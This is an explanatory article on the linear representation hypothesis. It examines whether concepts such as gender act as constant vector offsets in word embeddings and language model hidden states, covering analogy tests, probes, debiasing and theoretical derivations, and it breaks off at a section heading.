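# Are concepts linear translations in language model representation spaces?

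## What does it mean for a concept to be a translation?

Language models and text encoders represent text as vectors, which are lists of numbers, usually several hundred or several thousand long. A list of D numbers also marks a point in D-dimensional space, so we can measure the distance and direction from one text to another. Under the translation hypothesis, changing one concept in a text, such as the gender of the person it describes, moves the text's vector by nearly the same amount in the same direction, whatever the text. "Translation" here has its geometric meaning of adding one fixed vector to every point, which shifts the points together without rotating or stretching the set.

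The vectors can be embeddings or hidden states. An embedding is the single vector an encoder assigns to a word, sentence or passage. Hidden states are the vectors a language model computes for each token (a word or a piece of a word) at each of its layers. The hypothesis can be stated for both, but an answer for one may not hold for the other.

The idea is appealing because, if it is true, an engineer could turn any text about a man into the same text about a woman by adding one fixed vector to its representation. The best-known example comes from word vectors, where "king" is to "queen" as "man" is to "woman". Most researchers now discuss the idea under a broader name, the linear representation hypothesis. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 11 new papers using that phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025. They also found that the phrase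 covers several different claims, and that authors often use results about one layer or concept to justify methods for another.

### Counterfactual pairs

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) define a concept as any factor of variation that someone could change in isolation. Their example for gender is the pair of sentence openings "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England". Two texts that differ only in one concept form a counterfactual pair. The second is the counterfactual text of the first, which means the first text as it would read if the concept had its other value. The pair's offset is the difference between the two texts' vectors.

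Changing a concept "in isolation" can only mean leaving unchanged the concepts that vary independently of it. Gender and language vary independently, since English and French each have a word for a king and a word for a queen. The changes from English to French and from English to Russian do not, because the same word cannot end up in both languages.

Write s for the original text, s′ for its counterfactual and enc for the encoder. For a given concept, the hypothesis is then:

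enc(s′) − enc(s) ≈ v, for every counterfactual pair (s, s′)

The concept has a single v that is the same for every s, so the definition needs to state the range of s. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh, 2026) tested whether the change from two to three has a consistent direction in 46 image encoders. Within one kind of picture (dots, raised fingers, handwritten digits or spheres), it did in every model. Between kinds of picture, the direction carried over in only 46.9 percent of comparisons. The result may have little bearing on language, because a text spells out "three" where a picture does not. Even so, a vector that looks constant over a collection of short biographies may be constant only there.

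The claim also varies in how many concepts it covers. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a weak form of the linear representation hypothesis, in which some features are approximately linear directions, from a strong form, in which all or the vast majority are. Lee and colleagues point out that the weak form is nearly impossible to refute, because a defender can dismiss any counterexample as a feature the hypothesis doesn't cover. They recommend specifying the model, layer, concept and set of texts for every claim. The translation hypothesis then becomes many separate claims, some of which may be true while others are false.

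### Five claims that often run together

The formula above has weaker relatives, and much of the evidence that people offer for it bears on one of those instead.

| Claim | What must hold |
|---|---|
| Same vector | enc(s′) − enc(s) = v for every pair |
| Same direction | enc(s′) − enc(s) = αv, where α is positive but may differ from pair to pair |
| Shared subspace | every offset lies in one subspace of k dimensions, with k much smaller than D |
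| Different averages | the average vector of texts with one concept value differs from the average for the other value |
| Readable by a linear probe | some weights w and some number b make wᵀenc(s) + b positive for one concept value and negative for the other |

Only the same-vector claim, read approximately, is the translation hypothesis. Sonthalia and colleagues call it additive linearity and the same-direction claim directional linearity. Additive linearity also requires the shifts to have similar lengths. Suppose one text needs a shift of length 1 and another needs a shift of length 4 in the same direction. A fixed vector of length 2.5 in that direction is too long for the first and too short for the second. Park and colleagues require α to be positive, since "king" to "queen" and "woman" to "man" are opposite changes. The formal definition that Sonthalia and colleagues use lets α be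 any real number, so a pair whose offset pointed backwards would satisfy it, although their measurements keep track of sign and would reveal the reversal.

The shared-subspace claim is weaker still. The offsets may point in different directions as long as they all lie within, say, one plane. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) reasonably counts such a feature as linear, but there may be no single vector that someone editing the model could add. Park and colleagues use "subspace" more narrowly, to mean a one-dimensional subspace, so their "subspace" notion amounts to the same-direction claim.

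The remaining two claims don't involve offsets. To test whether the averages differ, a researcher needs only a set of texts for each value of the concept, and the texts don't have to be paired. Subtracting one set's average vector from the other's gives the mean-difference vector. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on the same two sets to predict the concept's value from a vector.

*LEACE* (Belrose and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method of concept erasure, which changes vectors so that a classifier can no longer predict a concept from them. The paper proves that a linear classifier can beat a constant guess if and only if the class averages are not all equal. The proof that equal averages rule this out is short. Under a convex loss (the usual kind of penalty for wrong predictions), a linear classifier does no better on a scattered class than it would if every point sat at the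 class average. If the averages are equal, every class is then reduced to the same point, so the classifier can't beat a constant guess. "The averages differ" and "a linear probe does somewhat better than guessing" are therefore the same condition. The table's last row requires perfect separation, which is a stronger condition.

Neither perfect separation nor a constant offset implies the other. If four texts have vectors at 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a line and the concept adds exactly 1 to each, the new vectors lie at 1, 2, 3 and 4. The translation is exact, but the two classes overlap at three points, so no probe can separate them perfectly. The two-sentence example below shows the reverse case, a perfect probe without a constant offset, which matters more for editing.

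A mean-difference vector equals the average offset when the two sets of texts consist of counterfactual pairs. Otherwise, it also includes whatever else distinguishes the sets. If the texts about women came mostly from blogs and the texts about men mostly from newspapers, the "gender" vector would partly capture the difference between blogs and newspapers. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of what makes models decline to answer, raises this objection to earlier work on refusal, which took its two sets of prompts from independent sources. The study instead builds pairs from a common template, changing the phrase in one slot to move the query from one set to the other.

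### Why an offset and a probe's weights are different objects

In a model with D-dimensional vectors, an offset and the weights of a linear probe are both lists of D numbers. People therefore compare them and use one in place of the other, for example by adding probe weights to hidden states as if they were offsets. Yao and colleagues explain what goes wrong by examining how a change of coordinates affects each one.

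Let each vector h become h′ = Ah + t, where A is an invertible matrix and t a fixed vector. This is an affine map; a translation is the special case in which A is the identity matrix. Take a pair with vectors h₁ and h₂ and offset v = h₂ − h₁. In the new coordinates the offset is

(Ah₂ + t) − (Ah₁ + t) = A(h₂ − h₁) = Av

The t cancels and the offset becomes Av. A probe must still give each text the same score as before. If its old score was wᵀh, its new weights must be w′ = A⁻ᵀw (the inverse of A, transposed, times w), so that w′ᵀAh = wᵀA⁻¹Ah = wᵀh. A change in the constant b absorbs the leftover t.

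For example, suppose the offset and the probe weights are both (1, 1), and A stretches the first coordinate tenfold. The offset becomes (10, 1) and the probe weights become (0.1, 1). The two vectors were identical but are now about 79 degrees apart, although the texts and the probe's classifications haven't changed. Yao and colleagues prove that, in two or more dimensions, no rule for converting probe weights into offsets is consistent under all invertible linear changes of coordinates, except the rule that sends everything to zero. The conversion therefore requires first choosing an inner product, which defines length and angle. The direction of a probe can then be meaningfully compared with the direction of an offset, and rotation and uniform rescaling don't affect the comparison. Using the probe's weights themselves as a displacement also depends on an absolute scale.

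Park and colleagues show that training does not determine a unique set of coordinates for a language model's representations. At its final layer, the model scores each candidate next word by taking the inner product of a vector for the context and a vector for the word. If someone multiplies all the word vectors by an invertible matrix A and all the context vectors by A⁻ᵀ, every inner product stays the same, and so does every prediction. The training objective depends only on these predictions, so both versions have the same loss, even though their angles and lengths can differ. Each trained model still has one particular set of coordinates, and the angles in it are facts about that model. Yao and colleagues accept this, but ask researchers to check such angles across training runs before attributing them to anything more general than a single run.

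The exact translation hypothesis does not depend on the choice of coordinates. If every offset equals v in one set of coordinates, every offset equals Av in another, where A is the matrix that converts between them. An approximate version may hold in one set of coordinates but not another, because whether offsets are "nearly the same" depends on how length is measured.

A probe's weights reflect whatever helps separate the two classes, including things that merely accompany the concept. Park and colleagues note that if French texts were disproportionately about men, a gender probe could make use of whether a text is French. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) measured this effect in image classifiers. The researchers added artificial concepts to pictures, such as a timestamp on photographs of skin lesions or extra brightness in X-rays of hands, so they had each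 picture with and without the concept and could compute the true offset. In every convolutional layer of one network, and on all three datasets, the mean-difference vector was closer to the true offsets than the probe's weights were. The probe's weights were better at telling the classes apart, which is what they are fitted to do.

Steering a language model also shows that success at reading a concept is weak evidence about editing it. Steering means changing the model's hidden states while it generates text, often by adding a fixed vector. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports cases from medical question answering in which a linear probe could read the relevant information but adding a fixed vector did not correct the behaviour. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) describes the reverse case, in which added vectors induced a task even though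 the model's own output layer could not decode the task-relevant information from the hidden states.

### Two sentences that trade places

A mean-difference vector can fail even when it is computed correctly from real counterfactual pairs. As a hypothetical example, suppose an encoder maps sentences to points in a two-dimensional space, including "He is a nurse" and "He is a pilot".

| | Original | Counterfactual | Offset |
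|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence 1 (nurse) | (0, 0) | (3, 0) | (3, 0) |
| Sentence 2 (pilot) | (0, 1) | (3, −1) | (3, −2) |

A probe that takes the sign of the first coordinate minus 1.5 separates the two genders perfectly. The average of the originals is (0, 0.5) and the average of the counterfactuals is (3, −0.5), so the mean-difference vector is (3, −1). We then add this vector to each original.

Sentence 1: (0, 0) + (3, −1) = (3, −1)

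Sentence 2: (0, 1) + (3, −1) = (3, 0)

The two shifted points are exactly the two points of the target class, so no classifier, linear or otherwise, could tell the shifted set from the real one. But the nurse sentence has moved to (3, −1), the vector of "She is a pilot", and the pilot sentence has moved to the vector of "She is a nurse". Both sentences have changed gender as intended and also swapped occupations.

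The example satisfies the two claims about classes but none of the three about offsets, because the offsets (3, 0) and (3, −2) point in different directions and together span the whole plane. Researchers usually compare offsets by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A researcher might still be encouraged here, because the two offsets have a cosine of 0.83 with each other, and cosines of 0.95 and 0.96 with their average. The cosine also depends on the coordinates. Shrinking the second coordinate to a tenth raises the cosine between the offsets to 0.998, and stretching it tenfold lowers the cosine to 0.15, although the swap happens in the original coordinates and in both rescaled versions.

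A better comparison is with the distance between different texts that share a concept value. Each shifted sentence misses its proper counterfactual by a distance of 1, which is less than a third of the length of the gender offset but equal to the distance between the nurse and pilot sentences. An error that is small relative to the offset can therefore be large relative to the differences between sentences.

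The map that gets both sentences right adds 3 to the first coordinate and flips the sign of the second. It is affine and, like the translation, carries the original class exactly onto the target class. *MUtE* (Saillenfest, 2026) shows that this problem is general. For methods that erase a concept by making its classes' distributions coincide, infinitely many maps meet the requirement, and each pairs texts with counterfactuals differently. Choosing among them requires a criterion besides the distributions. Saillenfest prefers maps close to a translation, which is sensible if the translation hypothesis holds for the concept, but this selects the wrong map for the nurse and the pilot.

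An optimal transport map, which turns one distribution into another while minimizing the average squared distance that points move, would also make the swap. The squared distances add up to 20 for the translation and 22 for the correct pairing.

This matters for measurement because photographs seldom come in counterfactual pairs. Sonthalia and colleagues therefore built approximate pairs by matching vectors across the two classes to minimise the total distance, on the stated assumption that nearby vectors agree in their other concepts. For the four points above, their procedure would pair the male nurse with the female pilot and the male pilot with the female nurse. Both offsets would be (3, −1), so consistency would look perfect. Researchers who work with text can usually write the counterfactual sentence and encode it instead.

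An invented example with two points shows that a swap can happen, but not how often it happens in embeddings with hundreds of dimensions. Some uses of the hypothesis also don't need it to hold exactly. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* observes that features which only partly satisfy the linear properties are often good enough for steering. The goal of steering may only be a general push towards politeness, for example. Rewriting a particular text requires more precision, because the edited vector, called the counterfactual representation, has to be the vector of one particular sentence.

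*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of robot-control models, offers three useful, increasingly strict tests. The first is whether a probe reads a feature on inputs like those in its training data, the second is whether the same probe still works after a counterfactual change to the input, and the third is how closely a shifted vector approximates the vector of the true counterfactual. In the nurse and pilot examples, the probe passes the first two tests, but the shifted vector fails the third.

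To test the translation hypothesis, researchers have to answer three questions. First, are the offsets constant when measured on real counterfactual pairs over a stated range of texts? Second, does adding one fixed vector change the concept both in a probe's output and in the words produced by a steered language model or an inverter (a model that recovers a text from its embedding)? Third, does the rest of the meaning, such as the nurse's occupation, stay the same?

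## Do word vectors have constant offsets?

The translation hypothesis began with word vectors, which give every word one fixed embedding. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Chen and colleagues, 2013) introduced the networks behind word2vec, a program that learns such embeddings from large amounts of text. One network predicts a word from its neighbours, and the other, Skip-gram, predicts the neighbours from the word. Neither network is explicitly trained on gender or capital cities. Yet Mikolov, Wen-tau Yih and Geoffrey Zweig had already found, with an earlier kind of network, that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector whose closest word is "queen".

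### Solving analogies by arithmetic

To measure how often this works, Mikolov and colleagues wrote 19,544 questions of the form "a is to b as c is to what?" Of these, 8,869 were semantic (capitals, currencies, cities and their states, gender) and 10,675 were syntactic (plurals, tenses, comparatives and so on). If d is the right answer and the offsets b − a and d − c are equal, then d = b − a + c. That sum almost never exactly equals a word's vector, so the method picks the word whose vector has the highest cosine with it. Only the expected word counts as correct, so even a synonym is marked wrong.

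Their best Skip-gram vectors, trained on six billion words, scored 66.1 percent on the semantic questions and 65.1 percent on the syntactic ones. Guessing at random from a vocabulary of a million words would score close to zero. Averaging the offsets of ten example pairs, instead of using the offset of a single pair, raised accuracy by about ten percentage points.

Accuracy depends heavily on the relation. In *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, Levy and Goldberg (2014) trained word2vec on Wikipedia and used a variant of the rule that multiplies and divides similarities instead of adding and subtracting them. Accuracy was 91 percent on well-known capitals, 86 percent on comparatives, 76 percent on gendered family words and 72 percent on plural nouns, but only 24 percent on turning adjectives into adverbs and 15 percent on currencies. The overall score therefore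 depends a lot on the mix of questions. More than half of the semantic questions are about capitals, and only 506 are about gender. Lee and colleagues point out that GloVe, another set of word vectors, scored 75 percent on analogy tests of this kind but under 30 percent on the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS), which has 40 relations with 50 word pairs each.

### The excluded words

Mikolov and colleagues exclude the three question words, a, b and c, when they search for the word nearest to b − a + c. When Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, allowed them as answers, the nearest word was c in 93 percent of cases and b in another 5 percent, so without this exclusion the arithmetic hardly ever produces the right word. Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, also found that c was the most likely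 answer on BATS.

Excluding c gives its close neighbours a large advantage, and d is often one of them. Suppose that all word vectors have length 1, that c and d have a cosine of 0.6, and that the offset b − a has length 1 and is at right angles to both. This offset has nothing to do with the relation between c and d, but the sum b − a + c still has a cosine of 0.71 with c, 0.42 with d and about 0 with an unrelated word. If we exclude c, and no other word is closer to the sum than d, the method returns d and is counted as correct.

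Linzen measured how much of the accuracy could come from neighbours alone. Ignoring a and b and returning the nearest neighbour of c solved 70 percent of the plural questions. Subtracting the offset instead of adding it still solved 45 percent. Over the whole test, however, the nearest neighbour solved only about 24 percent and the offset method 60 percent, so the offset contributes something.

A constant offset should also work equally well in both directions, since going from d back to c only flips its sign. When Linzen reversed the questions, accuracy fell by 11 points on average, and on well-known capitals it fell from 90 to 53 percent. The largest fall, from 69 to 17 percent, was for American cities and their states. Their offsets can't be exactly constant, because two cities in California have different vectors but share a state.

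Levy and Goldberg explain algebraically why neighbours matter so much. If all word vectors have length 1, choosing the word x closest to b − a + c is the same as choosing the x that maximizes

cos(x, b) − cos(x, a) + cos(x, c)

The largest of the three similarity terms can outweigh the other two. For "London is to England as Baghdad is to what?", the method returns Mosul instead of Iraq. Iraq is slightly more similar to England than Mosul is (0.153 against 0.130), but Mosul is much more similar to Baghdad than Iraq is (0.755 against 0.631).

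They also tried a rule that uses direction alone, choosing the x for which x − c is most nearly parallel to b − a. On Mikolov's questions, accuracy fell from 62.7 percent with the usual rule to 14.5 percent. If the offsets had been exactly constant, the right word would have had a cosine of 1, which no other word could beat, so the offsets were not exactly constant for most questions. The rule is a harsh test of approximate constancy because it ignores how far x is from c. For "man is to woman as king is to what?", it tends to find words that are female but not royal. On a different test, which supplied a short list of related candidates, direction alone did better than the usual rule (44.8 against 38.5 percent).

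### How parallel would the offsets have to be?

Rogers and colleagues suggest that the method returns c because the offset b − a is usually too small to move c far. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, rule this out by showing that the offsets are about as long as the word vectors. The method fails because the offsets point in different directions.

For vectors of length 1, we can work out how much agreement the literal method needs. The sum b − a + c is closer to d than to c when its inner product with d − c is positive, which means

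(b − a) · (d − c) > 1 − cos(c, d)

The squared length of d − c is 2 − 2cos(c, d), which is twice the right-hand side. So if the offsets are equally long, d ranks above c only when the cosine between the offsets is above 0.5. In the word2vec vectors that Fournier and colleagues tested, the average cosine between offsets was about 0.3 even for inflections, the most consistent type of relation, so it is unsurprising that c usually ranks above d.

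Rogers and colleagues took ten verb pairs such as "tell" and "retell" and added each pair's offset to "marry". Only the offset from "apply" to "reapply" gave "remarry". The others gave "marries", "marrying", "fiancée", "betrothed" and "eloped". The distance from "marry" to "remarry" is the same every time, so the different answers must come from differences between the offsets. However, "remarry" was often nearly as close to the result as the word chosen.

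Some of this irregularity may come from the words rather than the concept. A word vector blends all the uses of a word, so the vector for "queen" also reflects articles about the rock band, and "king" has no matching component. Rogers and colleagues doubt that better text would remove the problem, since they see no reason adding "re-" should change the contexts of every verb by the same amount.

### True pairs against shuffled pairs

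An average cosine of 0.3 is well below the 1 that constant offsets would have, but above the average of 0 for offsets between random pairs of words. Fournier and colleagues show that this difference can arise even when the paired words don't share the relation. Country names cluster in one region of the space and capitals in another, so any offset from a country to a capital points roughly the same way, including the one from France to Beijing.

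They therefore use two scores. The offset concentration score is the average cosine between the offsets within a relation. The pairing consistency score is the probability that a cosine drawn at random from the true pairs is higher than one drawn from shuffled pairs, in which each start word gets the wrong end word from the same relation. This probability is averaged over 50 shuffles. A score of 0.5 means the offsets of the true pairs are no more parallel than those of the shuffled pairs, and 1 means the cosines from the true pairs are always higher.

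The results for word2vec on BATS, from Fournier and colleagues, were:

| Type of relation | Analogy accuracy, question words excluded | Analogy accuracy, question words allowed | Average cosine, true pairs | Average cosine, shuffled pairs | Pairing consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection (follow, followed) | 68.6% | 9.9% | 0.295 | 0.111 | 0.851 |
| Derivation (bake, baker) | 15.8% | 0.5% | 0.156 | 0.088 | 0.679 |
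| Encyclopedic (Athens, Greece) | 19.8% | 20.3% | 0.198 | 0.170 | 0.559 |
| Lexical (sofa, couch) | 6.3% | 0.6% | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.539 |

Inflection clearly passes, and derivation passes less convincingly. Encyclopedic relations score higher than derivation on the analogy test but have much lower pairing consistency, because most of their parallelism remains after shuffling. Lexical relations, such as synonyms and antonyms, have almost no common direction even before shuffling. Oddly, encyclopedic accuracy doesn't fall when the question words are allowed as answers. This probably has to do with questions such as "snow is to white as sugar is to what?", where the usual rule excludes the right answer, "white".

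Fournier and colleagues report scores by group. Capitals and gender are both in the encyclopedic group, along with animal sounds, the colours of things and the occupations of famous people, so gender alone may score higher than the group's low 0.559. The high analogy accuracy for capitals is weak evidence of a constant offset, because clustering and similarity between neighbours can also produce high accuracy.

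The average offset over a set of pairs is the mean-difference vector, which stays the same however we shuffle the matches between words. The gain that Mikolov and colleagues got from averaging ten pairs could therefore come from a better estimate of the direction from one class to the other, even if countries don't share the same offset to their own capitals. The nurse and pilot examples in the previous section have the same problem.

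The pattern holds for other embeddings. Pairing consistency for inflections was 0.860 in GloVe and 0.924 in Numberbatch, which also draws on a database of general knowledge. Like the 2020 study, *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies* (2021) treats directional regularities as real, beyond the effects of similarity, but rejects the standard analogy test as a way to measure them. *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy* (Chen, Peterson and Griffiths, 2017) compared vector arithmetic with human judgments of how similar two relations are, and also found that it captures some relations better than others.

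Inflected word pairs share a direction, but their offsets are far from constant, because most of each offset is specific to the pair. If we scale every offset in a relation to length 1, the single vector that approximates them with the least squared error is their average. With 50 pairs and an average cosine of 0.295, using this average for every pair gives a root-mean-square error of about 0.83, compared with 1 for adding nothing. The error is about 0.89 for encyclopedic relations and 0.97 for lexical relations.

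### The gender direction

Gender became the best-studied concept in word vectors because researchers were concerned about social bias. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) found that in word2vec vectors trained on Google News, the offset from "woman" to "man" resembles both the offset from "queen" to "king" and the offset from "homemaker" to "computer programmer". The paper also projected occupations onto the line between "she" and "he". Those at the "she" end included "homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist", and those at the "he" end included "maestro", "skipper" and "philosopher".

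Excluding the question's own words from the possible answers distorts some of these examples. Under this standard rule, "man is to doctor as woman is to what?" cannot have the answer "doctor". In *Fair is Better than Sensational*, Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019) argue that the way people built and used such analogies exaggerated some biases that may not exist and perhaps hid others. They don't dispute that word vectors contain human biases.

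Bolukbasi and colleagues found their gender direction by applying principal component analysis to pairs such as "she" and "he", rather than by using analogies. They first subtracted each pair's midpoint from both word vectors, which leaves half the offset for one word and minus half for the other. Principal component analysis then finds the directions along which these points vary most. This gives the line (or the plane, if we keep two components) that best fits the offsets, and reversing a pair doesn't change the result. A good fit would therefore support the shared-subspace claim but not the same-vector claim.

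To remove bias from a word that should be neutral, they subtract its projection onto this subspace. In *Exploring the Linear Subspace Hypothesis in Gender Bias Mitigation*, Vargas and Cotterell (2020) asked whether a non-linear version of this method would remove more bias. They used kernel methods, which in effect map the vectors non-linearly into a larger space and look for a linear subspace there. If gender followed a curve in the original space, this could capture parts of it that a linear subspace of the original space misses.

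Vargas and Cotterell found little difference between linear and non-linear methods of removing gender from word vectors. One of their tests measures how much more strongly career words than family words are associated with men. In word2vec, the effect size was 1.62 before removal, 1.33 after linear removal and between 1.31 and 1.32 after three kinds of non-linear removal. They also trained a non-linear classifier to tell the most male-associated words from the most female-associated ones. Its accuracy was 97.4 percent on the original vectors, 70.2 percent after linear removal and about 72 percent after non-linear removal. They conclude that a linear subspace is a suitable assumption for gender, but allow that some other non-linear method might do better.

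The conclusion depends on how well the underlying removal method works, and that method leaves much of the information in place. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) used a different approach for this reason. An accuracy of 70 percent is well above the 50 percent expected from guessing on balanced classes. *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) had already shown that distances between supposedly neutral words still reflect gender after debiasing, so gender information can be recovered from them. Moving a word along the gender direction would leave this other information unchanged.

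## Why would predicting text produce constant offsets?

Neither word2vec nor a language model has gender or tense as a training target, so any constant offset must be a by-product of the text, the training procedure or the formula that turns vectors into probabilities. This is easiest to explain at a language model's last layer, where the formula applies directly to the vectors.

### The argument for the last layer

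Write λ(x) for the vector that the last layer computes for a context x, and γ(y) for the output vector that the model stores for each word y. The softmax function turns their inner products into probabilities:

p(y | x) = exp(λ(x)·γ(y)) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of the numerators over the whole vocabulary, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. It cancels when we compare two words:

log [p(y | x) / p(y′ | x)] = λ(x)·(γ(y) − γ(y′))

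The left-hand side is the log-odds of y against y′. Now change one concept in the context, so that x becomes x′. Suppose this changes the log-odds of each word pair by an amount δ(y, y′), which may depend on the two words but not on the context. Then

(λ(x′) − λ(x))·(γ(y) − γ(y′)) = δ(y, y′)

Each word pair gives one linear equation for the offset λ(x′) − λ(x). If the differences γ(y) − γ(y′) span the D-dimensional space, these equations have only one solution, v. The equations are the same in every context, so the offset is too. Conversely, a constant offset v changes the log-odds of each pair by the same amount, v·(γ(y) − γ(y′)), in every context.

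If the log-odds of "she" against "he" always change by the same amount, that fixes one component of the offset. The other D − 1 components can still vary, so one word pair is far from enough to make the whole offset constant.

The spanning requirement is usually easy to meet, because a model has many more words than dimensions. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, consider it mild because training from random starting values almost never violates it. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025), in *All or None*, show that when it does fail, part of λ(x) can be distorted in any way without changing the model's output. A near failure also matters, because if the differences between output vectors have a component of at most 0.01 along some direction, an offset can vary by 10 units in that direction without changing any log-odds by more than 0.1.

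### Odds that would all have to change by the same factor

The premise about log-odds is much harder to satisfy. Suppose a model is given a sentence about a monarch called John, and its odds for "queen" against "king" as the next word are 1:9. Renaming the monarch Mary changes the odds to 9:1, which multiplies them by 81 and adds about 4.4 to the log-odds. Under the premise, the same change of gender must multiply the odds by 81 in every other context, so odds that start at 1:1 must become 81:1.

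After "He drew a card from the pack, and it was the", the words "queen" and "king" are about equally likely. They should stay that way when "he" becomes "she", because the pack hasn't changed. A constant offset would instead make "queen" 81 times as likely as "king".

The premise is more plausible when the next word refers to the person whose gender changed. Under Bayes' rule, a piece of evidence multiplies the odds by the same factor regardless of the other evidence, if the pieces are independent given the answer. But texts differ in how much evidence they contain. Changing the gender throughout a long biography full of pronouns might move the odds from 1:999 to 999:1, which adds 13.8 to the log-odds, about 3.1 times as much as before. If the changes for all other word pairs are also 3.1 times as large, the offset keeps its direction but becomes 3.1 times as long, which satisfies the same-direction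 claim but not the same-vector claim. In the card example, the change for "queen" against "king" disappears while the change for "her" against "his" may not, so even the direction may differ.

Whether last-layer offsets are constant therefore depends mostly on the model's predictions. Marconato and colleagues prove that if two models make identical predictions and have the same number of dimensions, and one meets the spanning requirement, their last-layer vectors differ only by an invertible linear map. An exact constant offset then appears in both models or in neither. The theorem doesn't establish which, and it doesn't involve meaning. Pairs of random strings would also have parallel output differences if their log-odds were proportional in every context.

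### Word vectors and their neighbours

The same reasoning is older than large language models. Its key quantity for word vectors is pointwise mutual information (PMI), the logarithm of how many times more often two words occur near each other than they would by chance. Levy and Goldberg showed in 2014 that, with no limit on the number of dimensions, word2vec would make the inner product of a word's vector w and a neighbour's vector c equal to their PMI minus a constant. Subtracting one word from another removes the constant:

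(w_king − w_queen)·c = log [p(c | king) / p(c | queen)]

If "man" and "woman" have the same ratio for every neighbour c, and the neighbours' vectors span the space, the two offsets are equal. But the ratios can't all match in real text, partly because "queen" also refers to the rock band.

This derivation needs a very large number of dimensions, but word vectors usually have only a few hundred. Arora, Li and colleagues (2015), in *RAND-WALK*, explain how so few can be enough. They model a writer's topic as a point drifting slowly over a sphere, and the probability of each word as growing exponentially with the inner product of its vector and the topic. They also assume that word vectors are spread evenly in all directions. The sum that normalizes the probabilities is then almost the same for every topic, and PMI is approximately proportional to the inner product of two word vectors.

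Arora and colleagues note that the approximation's error seems larger than the gap between the best and second-best answers to an analogy, so it could make the arithmetic pick the wrong word. They argue that the arithmetic still works because there are far more words than dimensions. Thousands of noisy equations determine a few hundred numbers, so much of the noise averages out.

*Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (2018) derives a condition that can be checked by counting words. Equal offsets have equal lengths, and the length of an offset depends on how often its two words occur together. If the rates at which the words recur near themselves are also constant, then PMI(x, y) + log p(x, y) must be the same for every pair (x, y) in the relation. For example, every country paired with its capital would need to have the same value. The derivation assumes that the vectors reproduce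 the word statistics exactly and that each word sometimes appears near itself.

*Analogies Explained* (2019) starts from paraphrase instead. If "king" and "woman" together predict the same neighbours as "queen" and "man", and the words in each pair contribute independently, then their PMI values add up and w_king + w_woman = w_queen + w_man. The paper includes explicit error terms for both assumptions. *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies* argues in response that the paraphrase relations this account requires don't hold in real text.

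### Attributes that act independently

These accounts mostly assume the matching ratios. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, derive them from a model of words. Each word is a list of binary attributes, such as royal or not and female or not, and each attribute multiplies the frequency of two words occurring together by its own factor. For illustration, let a shared gender multiply the frequency by 1.5 and a different gender by 0.5, and let the factors for royalty be 1.6 and 0.4. We can then work out how often four words occur near "princess", compared with chance:

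| Word | Frequency relative to chance | Logarithm (PMI) |
|---|---|---|
| man | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 | −1.61 |
| woman | 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6 | −0.51 |
| king | 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8 | −0.22 |
| queen | 1.5 × 1.6 = 2.4 | 0.88 |

Changing male to female adds 0.4 to the frequency for commoners and 1.6 for royals, but it adds 1.10 to the logarithm for both. The same happens with every other neighbour. Changing one attribute therefore always shifts word vectors built from PMI by exactly the same vector. Vectors built from the raw ratios behave this way only under restrictive conditions, such as when every attribute has a weak effect of about the same size.

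The model also explains why analogies survive when researchers delete every sentence that contains both words of a pair, such as "king" and "queen". Each attribute affects a word's relations with the whole vocabulary, so the deleted pairs hold very little of the information. In a simulation with 12 attributes, Korchinski and colleagues kept only 15 percent of the possible words and added noise, and the arithmetic still worked very well. They also object to the assumption in *RAND-WALK* that word vectors are evenly spread, because it implies that the main directions of the PMI matrix are all equally strong, but in Wikipedia their strengths vary widely.

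Real word vectors are much less regular than this model predicts. Offsets between inflected words had an average cosine of only about 0.3 in the previous section, so attributes can't be as independent as the model assumes. Korchinski and colleagues note that the model leaves out words with several senses, such as "bank", and attributes arranged in hierarchies. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) has since extended this kind of explanation to hierarchies.

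### Statistics that produce curves

Word statistics can also predict that a concept will not be a translation. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) found in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* that how often two months occur together depends mainly on the time between them. They call this translation symmetry, but the term describes word counts and does not refer to adding a fixed vector.

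If the symmetry is exact, moving every month forward by one leaves all the inner products between their vectors unchanged. This move can be a rotation, and the months form a closed loop. It can't be a translation, because twelve equal steps must lead back to January, so each step would have to be zero. On a circle, the offset from January to February points in the opposite direction to the offset from July to August.

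Years don't repeat, so they form an open curve. Karkada and colleagues prove that the curve's coordinates are waves, with the slowest waves having the largest amplitudes. The step from one year to the next keeps changing direction, but a linear probe can still recover the year by combining these waves, and it becomes more accurate as it uses more of them.

The months still formed a loop in word vectors after the researchers removed every count of two months occurring together. Words such as "ski" and "beach" carry information about the season, and a handful of highly seasonal words was enough to put the months in order. Number words, which have no season, could not put them in order.

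The proofs cover only word vectors. The predicted shapes also match the ones found in text-embedding models and language models, but the theory doesn't include context. For example, when a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the representations of the months form a more circular shape from layer to layer, which the theory can't explain.

### What training a language model adds

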